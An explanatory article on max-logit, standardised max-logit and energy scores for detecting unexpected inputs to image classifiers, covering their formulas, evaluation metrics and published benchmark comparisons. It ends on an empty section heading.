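# Max-logit, standardised max-logit and energy scores for detecting unexpected inputs

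## What the scores are for and how detectors are judged

Max-logit, standardised max-logit and energy scores use a trained classifier's outputs to estimate whether an input resembles the classifier's training data. A classifier gives every input a label from a fixed list, even when none of the labels fits. A detector built on one of these scores computes the score for each input and flags the input as unexpected when the score falls below a chosen threshold.

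The usual example comes from driving. *Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows a street scene with dogs on the road. The network has classes such as road, car and person, but none for dogs, and it labels the dogs as road. A vehicle that relied on this output would have no reason to brake. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019), which tests how road-scene networks handle foreign objects, gives a similar case in which a leading network labels a tiger as a person with high confidence. A car would presumably stop for a person, so this error happens to be safer, but it has the same cause.

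### Why the network has to choose

For each class on its list, the network outputs one unnormalised number, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. Suppose a network with three classes outputs the logits 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are roughly 94%, 5% and 2%, and the network predicts the first class. The logits 14, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The probabilities of the known classes must also add up to one, so the network cannot assign any probability to "none of these".

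Adding a catch-all class is an unreliable way to detect unexpected inputs, because the model learns that class from particular training examples, and a new object, such as a dog, may not look like any of them. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) tested something close to this on road scenes, using the probability of an existing "background" class as the warning signal. This did much worse than using the ordinary softmax probabilities.

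A segmentation network must choose one of its known classes for every pixel. An image of 2048 by 1024 pixels requires about two million choices, each with its own set of logits. The detector therefore outputs a map of scores, and a good map marks the dog as unexpected but not the street around it.

### Familiar, unexpected and merely wrong

An in-distribution input is the kind that the network trained on. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from outside the training distribution, and in this field it usually shows an object of no known class. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for finding unknown objects in road images, defines OOD inputs by class, so a car in a colour that the network never saw does not count. Class boundaries are sometimes unclear, though. Chan and colleagues mention vans and rickshaws, which may or may not belong under "car", and for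 this reason they added a second task in which the detector must find any obstacle on the road, whether or not its class is known.

Researchers also separate near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data, from far-OOD inputs, which plainly differ from it. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that runs many detectors under common conditions, treats a dataset as near-OOD when only the content of the images changes and as far-OOD when their style changes too. The label depends on the training set. FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, is near-OOD for a network trained on handwritten digits and far-OOD for one trained on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Near-OOD sets need checking because they can include images of the training classes. Yang and colleagues had to remove 1,207 images of CIFAR-10 classes from one of theirs.

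Unfamiliar inputs are a different problem from ordinary mistakes. A network that calls a truck a car in fog has made an ordinary mistake, because truck is one of its classes. If it has no class for dogs, it cannot label a dog correctly. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treated these as separate problems but used the same score for both, the largest softmax probability, which is also called the softmax confidence and abbreviated as MSP.

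The same score can be good at detecting mistakes and bad at detecting unfamiliar objects. When Blum and colleagues looked for misclassified pixels in foggy and otherwise difficult street scenes, softmax confidence was competitive with more elaborate methods, but it was among the weakest at detecting foreign objects. This makes sense because softmax confidence falls whenever two known classes both fit an input, which suggests a mistake but is little evidence that the object is new.

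### Where the scores came from

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that softmax confidence was useful for ranking inputs, even though its absolute value was misleading. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but real digits tended to score even higher. A randomly chosen digit outscored a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. Softmax confidence has been the baseline for detectors ever since.

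Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the max-logit score, which is the largest logit, in a November 2019 preprint. They criticised the baseline for how it handles networks with hundreds or thousands of classes. Many of those classes look alike, so a network can split its probability among several of them and give a familiar image low confidence. The conference version, *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2022), added a test set of more than 700,000 images of unfamiliar species.

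*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the energy score, which combines all the logits into one number. It illustrates the gain with two images given to a CIFAR-10 network, one familiar and one from a set of house-number photographs. The softmax confidences are nearly equal, at 1.0 and 0.99, while the energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11 (signed so that higher means more familiar). This single hand-picked pair explains the idea but doesn't show how often it works.

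Standardised max-logit (SML) followed in 2021. Jung and colleagues noticed that the typical max-logit in road scenes differs considerably between classes, so an unexpected object that the model labels as road can get a higher max-logit than a real train. SML compares each max-logit with what is normal for the predicted class.

### What a single pass saves

All of these scores are by-products of one pass through the network, which the system has to make anyway in order to label the image. Several rival approaches need more:

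- An ensemble consists of several separately trained networks. Each of them processes the image, and disagreement among them counts as a warning.
- Repeated dropout runs one network many times with random parts of it switched off, and measures how much the answers vary.
- Image resynthesis uses a second network to redraw the scene from the predicted labels. A dog that the first network labelled as road should come back as road, and the mismatch with the original photograph gives it away.

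Jung and colleagues timed their method on one NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card with images of 2048 by 1024 pixels. The segmentation network alone took 60.54 milliseconds per image. Adding SML raised this to 61.41 milliseconds (about 16 frames per second), and two further steps that clean up the score map raised it to 75.02. A resynthesis method called SynthCP took 146.90 milliseconds (about 7 frames per second). Ten full dropout passes in sequence through the same network would take around 600 milliseconds.

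Detection methods can also reduce a network's accuracy. The dropout network that Blum and colleagues tested needed retraining, and its mean intersection over union (the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes) was 73.8% on ordinary street scenes, against 80.3% for the original network. A score computed from existing logits doesn't change the predicted labels unless someone acts on the flags.

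Additional computation sometimes improves detection. In the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, repeated dropout did worse than max-logit on both road datasets. Chan and colleagues found that, on both of their datasets, an ensemble did worse than plain softmax confidence but image resynthesis did considerably better. The case for single-pass scores is that they are fast, convenient and good enough for the job, and this last point needs testing each time.

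### Three measures on ten inputs

Papers in this field mostly report the same three measures, which a small invented example can illustrate. Suppose a detector gives the following scores to six familiar and four unexpected objects. A higher score marks an object as more familiar.

| Object | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Car | familiar | 12 |
| Road | familiar | 11 |
| Building | familiar | 10 |
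| Tree | familiar | 9 |
| Person | familiar | 8 |
| Dog | unexpected | 7 |
| Crate | unexpected | 5 |
| Loose tyre | unexpected | 4 |
| Distant bus | familiar | 3 |
| Sofa | unexpected | 2 |

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random familiar input scores as more familiar than a random unexpected one. The six familiar and four unexpected objects make 24 pairs. The top five familiar objects all score as more familiar than all four unexpected ones, which gives 20 correctly ordered pairs. The distant bus scores as more familiar than only the sofa, which adds one more. The AUROC is therefore 21/24, or 87.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. AUROC requires no threshold, and it is the same whether the detector's task is to find familiar inputs or unexpected ones.

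**Average precision (AP)** is the area under the precision-recall curve, here with unexpected inputs as the positives. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are unexpected, and recall is the share of unexpected inputs that the detector flags. To compute AP by hand, go up the table from the lowest score and note the precision each time an unexpected object turns up. At the sofa it is 1/1, at the tyre 2/3, at the crate 3/4 and at the dog 4/5. The average of these is about 80%. (Papers also call this measure AUPR or AuPRC, and implementations differ slightly in how they draw the curve between points.)

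Unlike AUROC, AP depends on how rare the unexpected inputs are. If the table held ten copies of every familiar object and the same unexpected ones, the AUROC would stay at 87.5%, but the AP would drop to about 42%, because each false alarm on the bus would count ten times. Unexpected objects are normally rare on roads, so Blum and colleagues chose AP as their main measure. This dependence on rarity also makes an AP figure hard to interpret without knowing the AP expected by chance, which is roughly the share of unexpected pixels in the test set.

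Comparing AP across datasets can mislead when the share of unexpected pixels differs. In the benchmark by Chan and colleagues, softmax confidence did far better relative to chance on the set of road obstacles than on the set of unknown objects, even though its AP was lower (15.7% compared with 28.0%). Unexpected pixels make up about 0.3% of the scored pixels in the obstacle set and about 14% in the unknown-object set.

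The area under the precision-recall curve also depends on which inputs count as positives. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on film reviews and used product reviews as the unexpected inputs. The area was 99% with film reviews as the positives, where chance would give 89%, and 60% with product reviews as the positives, where chance would give 11%. The same detector had an AUROC of 95%.

**FPR95** is a false positive rate at a 95% operating point. It is the value of one error rate when the other is fixed, but papers differ in which one they fix.

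Liu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both set the threshold so that the detector keeps 95% of familiar inputs, then measure the share of unexpected inputs that it wrongly accepts. This share is called the FPR95. With only six familiar objects in the table, keeping 95% means keeping all six, so the threshold must be just below the distant bus's score of 3. The detector then accepts the dog, the crate and the tyre, which are three of the four unexpected objects, so the FPR95 is 75%.

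The road-scene papers set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of unexpected pixels, then measure the share of familiar pixels it wrongly flags, called the FPR95. In the table, the detector has to catch all four unexpected objects, so the threshold goes just above the dog's score, at 7. Only the distant bus raises a false alarm, so the FPR95 is 1/6, or about 17%.

So the same ten scores yield 75% or 17%, both correctly called FPR95. Liu's version measures how many unexpected inputs the system misses if it rejects 5% of its normal inputs, while the road-scene version measures how much ordinary street it flags if it must catch nearly every foreign object. A detector that guesses at random gets 95% under both conventions. The type of image doesn't reliably indicate which convention a paper uses. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their measures with anomalies as the positives, and they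 tested whole photographs as well as road scenes.

They also computed the road-scene measures separately for each image and averaged the results, because the scores for all the pixels would not fit in memory. This in effect gives each image its own threshold, whereas a deployed detector with a fixed threshold would apply the same one to every image. The averaged figures are not directly comparable with those from a benchmark that pools all its pixels.

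The two conventions also react differently when the network gives a known label, with a high score, to an input that the label does not fit. Suppose the network now confidently labels the dog as road, and the dog's score rises from 7 to 13, the highest in the table. Under Liu's convention the FPR95 stays at 75%, because the detector already accepted the dog as familiar. Under the road-scene convention the detector can catch the dog only by flagging every familiar object too, so the FPR95 rises from 17% to 100%. The AUROC falls to 67% and the AP to 70%. A single such error matters less on a real test set, because the road-scene convention lets the detector miss 5% of the unexpected pixels, but one large object that the network confidently mislabels can easily cover more than that.

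## Computing the max-logit and energy scores

Both scores need only the logits that the network outputs for an input, or for one pixel in a segmentation network. With $K$ known classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the max-logit score is the largest of them:

$$M = \max_k z_k$$

The energy score uses all of them:

$$S_T = T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/T}$$

The logarithm is natural, and the user chooses the temperature $T > 0$. At $T = 1$, the sum is the denominator of the softmax.

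The energy score takes its name from physics. Liu and colleagues define the free energy of an input as $-S_T$, so a familiar input has low energy and a high energy score. Papers and software differ over the sign, and using the wrong one can easily break a detector. The Python library pytorch-ood returns the free energy, with $T = 1$ as the default, in *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.energy*, and the negative of the largest logit in *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.maxlogit*. In both cases a higher output means a more unexpected input, the reverse of the convention here.

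The following pseudocode computes both scores:

```
function scores(logits, T = 1):
    m = max(logits)
    total = 0
    for each z in logits:
        total = total + exp((z - m) / T)
    max_logit = m
    energy_score = m + T * log(total)
    return max_logit, energy_score
```

The code subtracts the largest logit before exponentiating and adds it back at the end. This prevents overflow without changing the result. In the 16-bit format float16, $e^z$ is too large to store once $z$ passes about 11, and logits of that size are common. Most numerical libraries have a "logsumexp" function that does this.

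Both scores have to be computed from the raw logits. Some networks output log-probabilities instead, and their exponentials always add up to one, so at $T = 1$ the energy score would be zero for every input. Their maximum would be the logarithm of the softmax confidence, not the max-logit score.

### How the scores are related

At $T = 1$, taking the logarithm of the softmax confidence gives an identity that Liu and colleagues also derive:

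$$\log p_{\max} = \log \frac{e^{M}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}} = M - S_1$$

The log of the softmax confidence is the max-logit minus the energy score. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why softmax confidence can be a poor detector. Familiar inputs tend to have both a high max-logit and a high energy score, and the subtraction cancels most of what the two share.

The identity can also be written as $S_1 = M - \log p_{\max}$, so the energy score exceeds the max-logit by 0.11 when the softmax confidence is 90%, by 0.69 when it is 50% and by 2.30 when it is 10%. If two inputs have the same largest logit, the one with the less confident prediction therefore gets the higher energy score and is treated as more familiar. Its other logits are higher, and they also raise the energy score.

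There is a limit to how much they can add. The last line of the pseudocode is

$$S_T = M + T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{(z_k - M)/T}$$

The largest logit contributes exactly 1 to this sum, and every other logit contributes more than 0 and at most 1. The sum is therefore between 1 and $K$, which gives

$$M \le S_T \le M + T \log K$$

The upper limit is reached when all the logits are equal. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) state the same bound in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* and describe the energy score as a smooth approximation of the max-logit. At $T = 1$ the two scores differ by at most 2.3 with ten classes and 6.9 with a thousand. They can rank two inputs in opposite order only if the inputs' max-logits differ by less than $T \log K$, so with more classes they can disagree about inputs whose max-logits are further apart.

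Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, compare the scores by how they treat the logits below the top one. Let $R$ be the log of the summed exponentials of those other logits. At $T = 1$,

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{R - M}}, \qquad S_1 = \log\left(e^{M} + e^{R}\right)$$

If $R$ rises while $M$ stays the same, softmax confidence falls, the max-logit doesn't change and the energy score rises. Under all three scores, a higher top logit suggests a more familiar input, but each score rests on a different assumption about the other logits. No assumption is right for every network. Shijo and colleagues tested three networks and found that a different score did best on each.

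### Worked examples

The table shows the formulas applied to five invented inputs. The first three are for a network with three classes, and the last two are for a network with 1,000 classes.

| Logits | Softmax confidence | Max-logit | Energy score ($T = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 1 | 0.9995 | 10 | 10.0005 |
| 5, −3, −4 | 0.9995 | 5 | 5.0005 |
| 9, 9, 1 | 0.4999 | 9 | 9.69 |
| one of 6, 999 of 0 | 0.29 | 6 | 7.25 |
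| one of 6.5, 999 of −3 | 0.93 | 6.5 | 6.57 |

Subtracting 5 from each of the logits (10, 2, 1) gives (5, −3, −4). The softmax probabilities stay the same, but the max-logit and the energy score both fall by 5.

The real pair of images from Liu and colleagues, with energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11, is close to this case. The identity gives their max-logits to within rounding. The house number's softmax confidence was 0.99, and $\log 0.99$ is about −0.01, so its max-logit was about 7.1. The familiar image's was about 11.2. The max-logit would have separated these two images just as well as the energy score did. The pair illustrates an advantage of both scores over softmax confidence, but it isn't a reason to prefer energy to max-logit.

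When two classes fit an input equally well, as with logits (9, 9, 1), they share almost all the probability. The softmax confidence is then just under 0.5, and a detector based on it might well flag the input. The max-logit is still 9, and the energy score is 9.69, which is $9 + \log 2$ plus a very small contribution from the third class. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed max-logit for networks with many similar classes because of this situation. If the image shows one of two similar dog breeds, the high max-logit and energy scores are appropriate. However, a new kind of animal that looks partly like each breed could produce the same logits, and none of the scores could distinguish the two cases.

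In the 1,000-class network, max-logit ranks the input with a top logit of 6.5 as more familiar than the one with a top logit of 6, but the energy score reverses the order. For the input with a top logit of 6, the top class adds about 403 to the sum of exponentials, and the other 999 classes add $e^0 = 1$ each, or 999 in total. For the other input, the top class adds about 665 and the other 999 classes add only about 50 in total.

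The better ranking depends on what the network's logits look like for unexpected inputs. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that these inputs often have flatter logits, with a lower maximum and higher values for the other classes. The input with a top logit of 6 fits that description, so if the pattern holds, max-logit ranks the two inputs correctly and energy doesn't. But the same paper finds that familiar and unexpected inputs often have similar mean logits, and the means here are about 0 and −3. The example therefore shows that the scores can disagree, but not how often they do.

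### What the temperature changes

As $T$ falls towards 0, the energy score approaches the max-logit, because the gap between them is at most $T \log K$. In the 1,000-class example, lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.5 changes the energy scores from 7.25 and 6.57 to about 6.00 and 6.50, so they now rank in the same order as the max-logits.

Raising $T$ makes the logits count more equally. When $T$ is large, each $z_k/T$ is small, and $e^{z_k/T}$ is close to $1 + z_k/T$. The sum is then close to $K(1 + \bar z/T)$, where $\bar z$ is the mean logit. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by $T$ gives $T \log K + \bar z$. One more term of the expansion shows how quickly the rest disappears:

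$$S_T - T \log K \approx \bar z + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(z)}{2T}$$

Here $\operatorname{Var}(z)$ is the variance of a single input's logits. For the logits (10, 2, 1), whose mean is 4.33, the exact value of the left-hand side is 8.90 at $T = 1$, 5.20 at $T = 10$ and 4.34 at $T = 1000$. The constant $T \log K$ doesn't affect how inputs rank, but it makes a threshold chosen at one temperature useless at another.

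This limit helps explain an experiment by Liu and colleagues. An earlier detector, ODIN, had worked better with a high softmax temperature, so they tried temperatures from 1 to 1,000 in the energy score of a CIFAR-10 network. The FPR95, measured at the threshold that keeps 95% of familiar inputs, rose as $T$ increased. They concluded that users can set $T = 1$ without tuning it. The experiment covered one network and no temperatures below 1, so it is evidence against large $T$ but doesn't show that $T = 1$ beats the max-logit limit.

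The mean logit is a poor score because the usual training loss, cross-entropy, does not directly train it. The loss is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. A gradient step on the logits raises the correct one in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and lowers each of the others in proportion to its own probability. These changes add up to zero, so the mean stays the same. At $T = 1000$, a variance of 10 in the logits adds only 0.005 to the energy score, and small accidental differences in the mean can outweigh that.

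Hendrycks and colleagues tested the mean logit on a different type of network, the multi-label network, which decides separately whether each class is present in an image. The changes to its logits therefore need not cancel. The mean logit had an AUROC of 47.9% on one dataset and 55.5% on the other, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while max-logit had 90.9% and 90.3%.

### Whether the energy score measures density

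Liu and colleagues also claimed on theoretical grounds that their score is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, a function that measures how likely each possible image is under the training distribution. If this were true in general, a low energy score would mean that the image was improbable, which would be a principled reason to flag it.

Liu and colleagues gave the derivation in the conference version of their paper. Any energy function defines a density if we exponentiate its negative and divide by the total over all possible inputs, $Z$:

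$$p(x) = \frac{e^{S_T(x)/T}}{Z}, \qquad \log p(x) = \frac{S_T(x)}{T} - \log Z$$

Nobody can compute $Z$ for realistic images, but it is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by energy score gives the same order as ranking them by $\log p(x)$. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) still uses essentially this argument.

The algebra is correct, but $p(x)$ in the equation is the density that the energy score itself defines. Almost any score is aligned with the log of a density defined this way. For example, if we exponentiate an image's average brightness and normalise the result, brightness is perfectly aligned with the log of a density that favours bright images. For detection, the density defined by the energy score needs to resemble the distribution that the training images came from, and ordinary classifier training doesn't ensure this.

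Adding a number $c(x)$, which can differ between inputs, to all the logits of an input $x$ doesn't change the differences between the logits, so the class probabilities, predicted labels and cross-entropy loss stay the same. But at $T = 1$ the energy score becomes $S_1(x) + c(x)$, and the max-logit also changes by $c(x)$. Two networks can therefore have the same loss on every training image but define very different densities.

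For example, if $c(x) = -S_1(x)$, the classifier is as accurate as before, but the energy score is zero for every input, so a detector based on it can do no better than guess. The max-logit becomes $M - S_1$, which ranks inputs exactly as softmax confidence does, so it loses its supposed advantage over softmax confidence.

This objection is older than the energy detector. In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) pointed out that shifting the logits leaves an ordinary classifier unaffected but changes the density, and they built a training method on this "extra degree of freedom". In *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, Burapacheep and Li (2024) similarly argued that the energy score "does not necessarily reflect the log-likelihood". Li also co-wrote the original energy paper.

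### Replies to the objection

Liu and colleagues changed their argument in a later revision of the paper. They dropped the derivation above (though the abstract and conclusion still claim alignment) and argued that cross-entropy training tends to raise the energy score of the training data. This is mostly right. If we treat the logits as directly adjustable, a small gradient step at $T = 1$ changes the energy score of a training image in proportion to

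$$p_y - \sum_k p_k^2$$

This value is never negative when the correct class has at least half the probability, as it does for most training images once a network is reasonably accurate. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 and the first class is correct, the value is 0.085, so the energy score rises. If the second class is correct, the value is −0.765 and the score falls.

A cross-entropy training step that raises the energy score of a training image may also raise the score of an unfamiliar image. A probability density must integrate to one, so raising it in one place means lowering it somewhere else, but cross-entropy does not constrain the energy score in this way.

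A more practical defence is that trained networks may not use much of the freedom that the loss allows. If familiar and unexpected inputs really do have similar mean logits, then large arbitrary shifts between them are unlikely. But this undermines the density claim in another way. Averaging $\log p_k = z_k - S_1$ over the classes gives

$$S_1 = \bar z - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k$$

If the mean logit $\bar z$ were the same for every input, the energy score would depend only on the class probabilities. It would then contain no separate information about how likely the image was, though it would still differ from softmax confidence because it would use the probabilities of all the classes.

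Burapacheep and Li changed the network instead. Their method forces the feature vector just before the output layer to have length one, and models each class as a cluster around a point on the unit sphere. The energy formula then gives the log-density of the features under that model, up to a constant and a scale factor. This removes most of the freedom to shift the logits. The method still assumes that the features form such clusters, and training again uses cross-entropy, which doesn't directly measure whether they do. The density is also defined over features, so two very different images with the same features get the same value.

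The most complete reply is the joint energy-based model (JEM) of Grathwohl and colleagues. It trains one network on both parts of

$$\log p(x, y) = \log p(x) + \log p(y \mid x)$$

The second part is ordinary classification. The first part raises the energy score on training images and lowers it on images that the model generates. The method generates each image by starting with noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the energy score, adding a little random noise at each step. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), which also uses JEMs, explains that the added noise makes this approximate sampling rather than a search for the single best image. With this term in the loss, adding $c(x)$ to the logits changes the loss because it changes $\log p(x)$, so training now pushes the network to match the data.

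Joint energy-based training is slow and lowers accuracy. Each model took about 36 hours to train on one graphics card, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.9%, compared with 95.8% for a standard network of similar design. Much of that loss came from removing batch normalisation, a common training aid, which by itself raised the error rate from 4.2% to 6.4%. In *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications*, Sustek (2023) describes the standard procedure as quite unstable, requiring careful tuning and frequent restarts. Adding an energy score to an ordinary classifier after training avoids these problems, but the classifier lacks the training that would justify calling the score a density.

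Even this training doesn't make density a good detector. The table gives AUROC figures for models trained on CIFAR-10, with three other datasets as the unexpected inputs. The energy figures come from Liu and colleagues and the rest from Grathwohl and colleagues. Glow is a generative model that learns a density without classifying anything.

| Score | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-100 | Faces (CelebA) |
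|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, log-density | 5% | 55% | 57% |
| JEM, log-density | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| JEM, softmax confidence | 89% | 87% | 79% |
| Ordinary classifier, energy score | 91% | 87% | 78% |

JEM's density did worse than the softmax confidence of the same network on all three datasets. It also did worse than the energy score of an ordinary classifier that wasn't trained to model the data. Glow almost always gave house numbers a higher density than the images it was trained on. The energy score probably works in these tests for some reason other than approximating the density well.

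Grathwohl and colleagues discuss how density can mislead in a space with very many dimensions, where a point can have high density and still be nothing like a typical sample. For a bell-shaped distribution in 1,000 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 32 units from it. A blank image might similarly have a high density and almost never occur. The researchers therefore proposed a score based on how sharply the log-density changes around an input, and found that it greatly outperformed JEM's log-density. Computing this score requires a backward pass through the network as well as the usual forward pass.

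## Choosing a score for an image classifier

Experiments haven't found one score that is generally best at detecting unexpected inputs, and the formulas alone don't show which will work best. The ranking changes with the number of classes, the network, the unexpected images and the performance measure. Published comparisons can narrow the choice for a new classifier but rarely settle it.

### Early results on small images

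Liu and colleagues compared the energy score with softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs from 10 and 100 classes. They trained a Wide ResNet, a type of convolutional network, on each dataset and used six other sets of images as the unexpected inputs. They measured FPR95, the share of unexpected images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. On CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 was 51.04% with softmax confidence and 33.01% with the energy score. On CIFAR-100, the averages were 80.41% and 73.60%, respectively.

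The separate results for CIFAR-10 are more mixed than the average. All figures are percentages.

| Unexpected images | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, energy | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN-Crop (scenes) | 30.80 | 8.26 | 95.65 | 98.35 |
| LSUN-Resize (scenes) | 52.15 | 27.58 | 91.37 | 94.24 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 56.03 | 33.68 | 89.83 | 92.62 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 59.48 | 40.14 | 88.20 | 89.89 |
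| SVHN (house numbers) | 48.49 | 35.59 | 91.89 | 90.96 |
| Textures | 59.28 | 52.79 | 88.50 | 85.22 |

For house numbers and textures, the energy score has a better FPR95 but a worse AUROC. This can happen because FPR95 describes a single threshold and AUROC covers all of them. The energy score accepts fewer textures at the 95% threshold, but its worse AUROC means that it must do worse at some other thresholds.

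The average also depends on which image sets go into it. The energy score reduced FPR95 most on LSUN-Resize, LSUN-Crop and iSUN. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an expanded version of the earlier benchmark, left out LSUN-Resize because its images contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial. Liu and colleagues didn't include max-logit in these comparisons. Their results are a reason to try an alternative to softmax confidence, but they don't show that the alternative should be the energy score.

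### Why many classes can hurt softmax confidence

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed max-logit because softmax confidence can fall sharply when similar classes share the probability. Suppose a network has 1,000 classes, of which 20 are dog breeds. For a photograph of a dog of one of these breeds, it outputs a logit of 10 for the correct breed, 9 for each of the other 19 breeds and 0 for everything else. The softmax confidence is only 12%. If the network had a single dog class with a logit of 10 in place of the 20 breeds, the confidence would be 96%.

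If an unexpected object has the logits from the earlier 1,000-class example, one of 6 and 999 of 0, its softmax confidence is 29%, which ranks it as more familiar than the dog. Max-logit ranks them correctly, with 6 for the object and 10 for the dog, and so does the energy score, with about 7.2 and 12.1.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested max-logit at this scale on networks trained on ImageNet-21K-P, a collection of photographs with about 11,000 classes. Their unexpected images came from Species, their own collection of photographs of animals, plants and other organisms outside those classes. They used a ResNet, which is convolutional; a Vision Transformer (ViT), which splits the image into patches and relates them to one another; and an MLP-Mixer, which also works on patches but has a simpler design. The table gives the AUROC for some of the ten groups of organisms and the mean of all ten,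 with softmax confidence first and max-logit second.

| Unexpected organisms | ResNet | ViT | Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microorganisms | 76.3 / 82.4 | 69.3 / 81.0 | 72.7 / 84.9 |
| Plants | 68.4 / 75.8 | 65.7 / 72.9 | 67.2 / 73.9 |
| Fish | 40.6 / 55.5 | 41.2 / 53.6 | 41.8 / 53.4 |
| Mammals | 45.0 / 50.0 | 47.6 / 47.5 | 48.1 / 46.3 |
| Mean of all ten groups | 54.6 / 63.2 | 53.7 / 61.9 | 54.7 / 62.5 |

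Max-logit raised the mean by about eight points on each network. Hendrycks and colleagues write that it did better on every test set, but their figures for mammals contradict this for the ViT and the Mixer. An AUROC below 50% means that these networks gave a new mammal a higher score than a familiar image more often than not. The new mammals presumably resembled some of the training classes closely. Even the mean of 63.2% is weak, since guessing would give 50%.

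Max-logit improved detection much more in multi-label networks. Hendrycks and colleagues trained them on PASCAL VOC and COCO, two collections of everyday scenes, and took the unexpected images from 20 other classes. FPR95 here is the share of familiar images that the detector flags when it detects 95% of unexpected ones. On VOC, FPR95 fell from 82.3% with softmax confidence to 35.6% with max-logit, and on COCO it fell from 81.8% to 40.4%. The mean logit did worse than either, at 98.2% on VOC and 94.5% on COCO.

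VOC has only 20 classes, so the number of classes can't explain these gains. A more likely reason is that the softmax doesn't suit multi-label networks. If a picture shows a person, a dog and a car, all three logits should be high, but softmax probabilities must sum to one, so each class gets only about a third. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves called this use of softmax confidence naive. Their result is good evidence for max-logit in multi-label networks, but little evidence for it in networks that choose a single label.

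### Four training sets under the same conditions

Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 detection methods, including these three scores, under common conditions. They trained a ResNet-18 three times on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 and averaged the results. For ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes and includes ImageNet-200 as a subset, they used one existing ResNet-50. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over the test sets in each group.

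| Training set | Near-OOD, softmax | Near-OOD, max-logit | Near-OOD, energy | Far-OOD, softmax | Far-OOD, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 87.5 | 87.6 | 90.7 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 81.1 | 80.9 | 77.8 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 | 82.9 | 82.5 | 90.1 | 90.9 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.0 | 76.5 | 75.9 | 85.2 | 89.5 |

For far-OOD images, max-logit and energy were within 0.3 points of each other on CIFAR-10 and both ImageNet sets, so the choice between them mattered little in these tests. Both beat softmax confidence on these images, by half a point on CIFAR-10 and by more than four points on ImageNet-1K.

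For near-OOD images, all three scores are within a point of one another. Softmax confidence did best on CIFAR-10, but its half-point lead is about the size of the variation between training runs. Its lead on ImageNet-200 is also small, but results there varied by less than 0.1 points between runs, so chance variation in training is unlikely to explain it. Softmax confidence came last on CIFAR-100 but first on ImageNet-200, which has twice as many classes, so it doesn't simply get worse as classes are added. The dilution argument depends on how many classes resemble one another and how the network divides probability among them, neither of which is measured by the class count.

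The labels "near" and "far" are also easy to misread. On CIFAR-100, the far-OOD images, such as digits and textures, were harder to detect than the near-OOD ones. ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover so much that Zhang and colleagues couldn't easily sort the OOD test sets by content, so they sorted them by how well detectors performed. A low near-OOD figure on ImageNet is therefore partly a result of the definition, and isn't independent evidence that similar objects are harder to detect.

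Zhang and colleagues also tested the methods after adding corrupted images, images in other styles such as drawings, and newly collected photographs, all showing known ImageNet classes. A good detector should still accept a blurred photograph of a dog as familiar, but the near-OOD AUROC of most methods dropped by more than ten points on ImageNet-1K. For softmax confidence, it fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and the far-OOD AUROC fell from 85.2% to 72.3%.

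Some of these extra flags would be useful in practice, because the network mislabelled many of the altered images. Its accuracy fell from 76% to 54% on the enlarged set of familiar images. But someone who wants to find new objects, not mistakes, would get many false alarms whenever the lighting or the camera changed. This problem doesn't show up in a comparison that uses only clean familiar images.

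### The same classes with different networks

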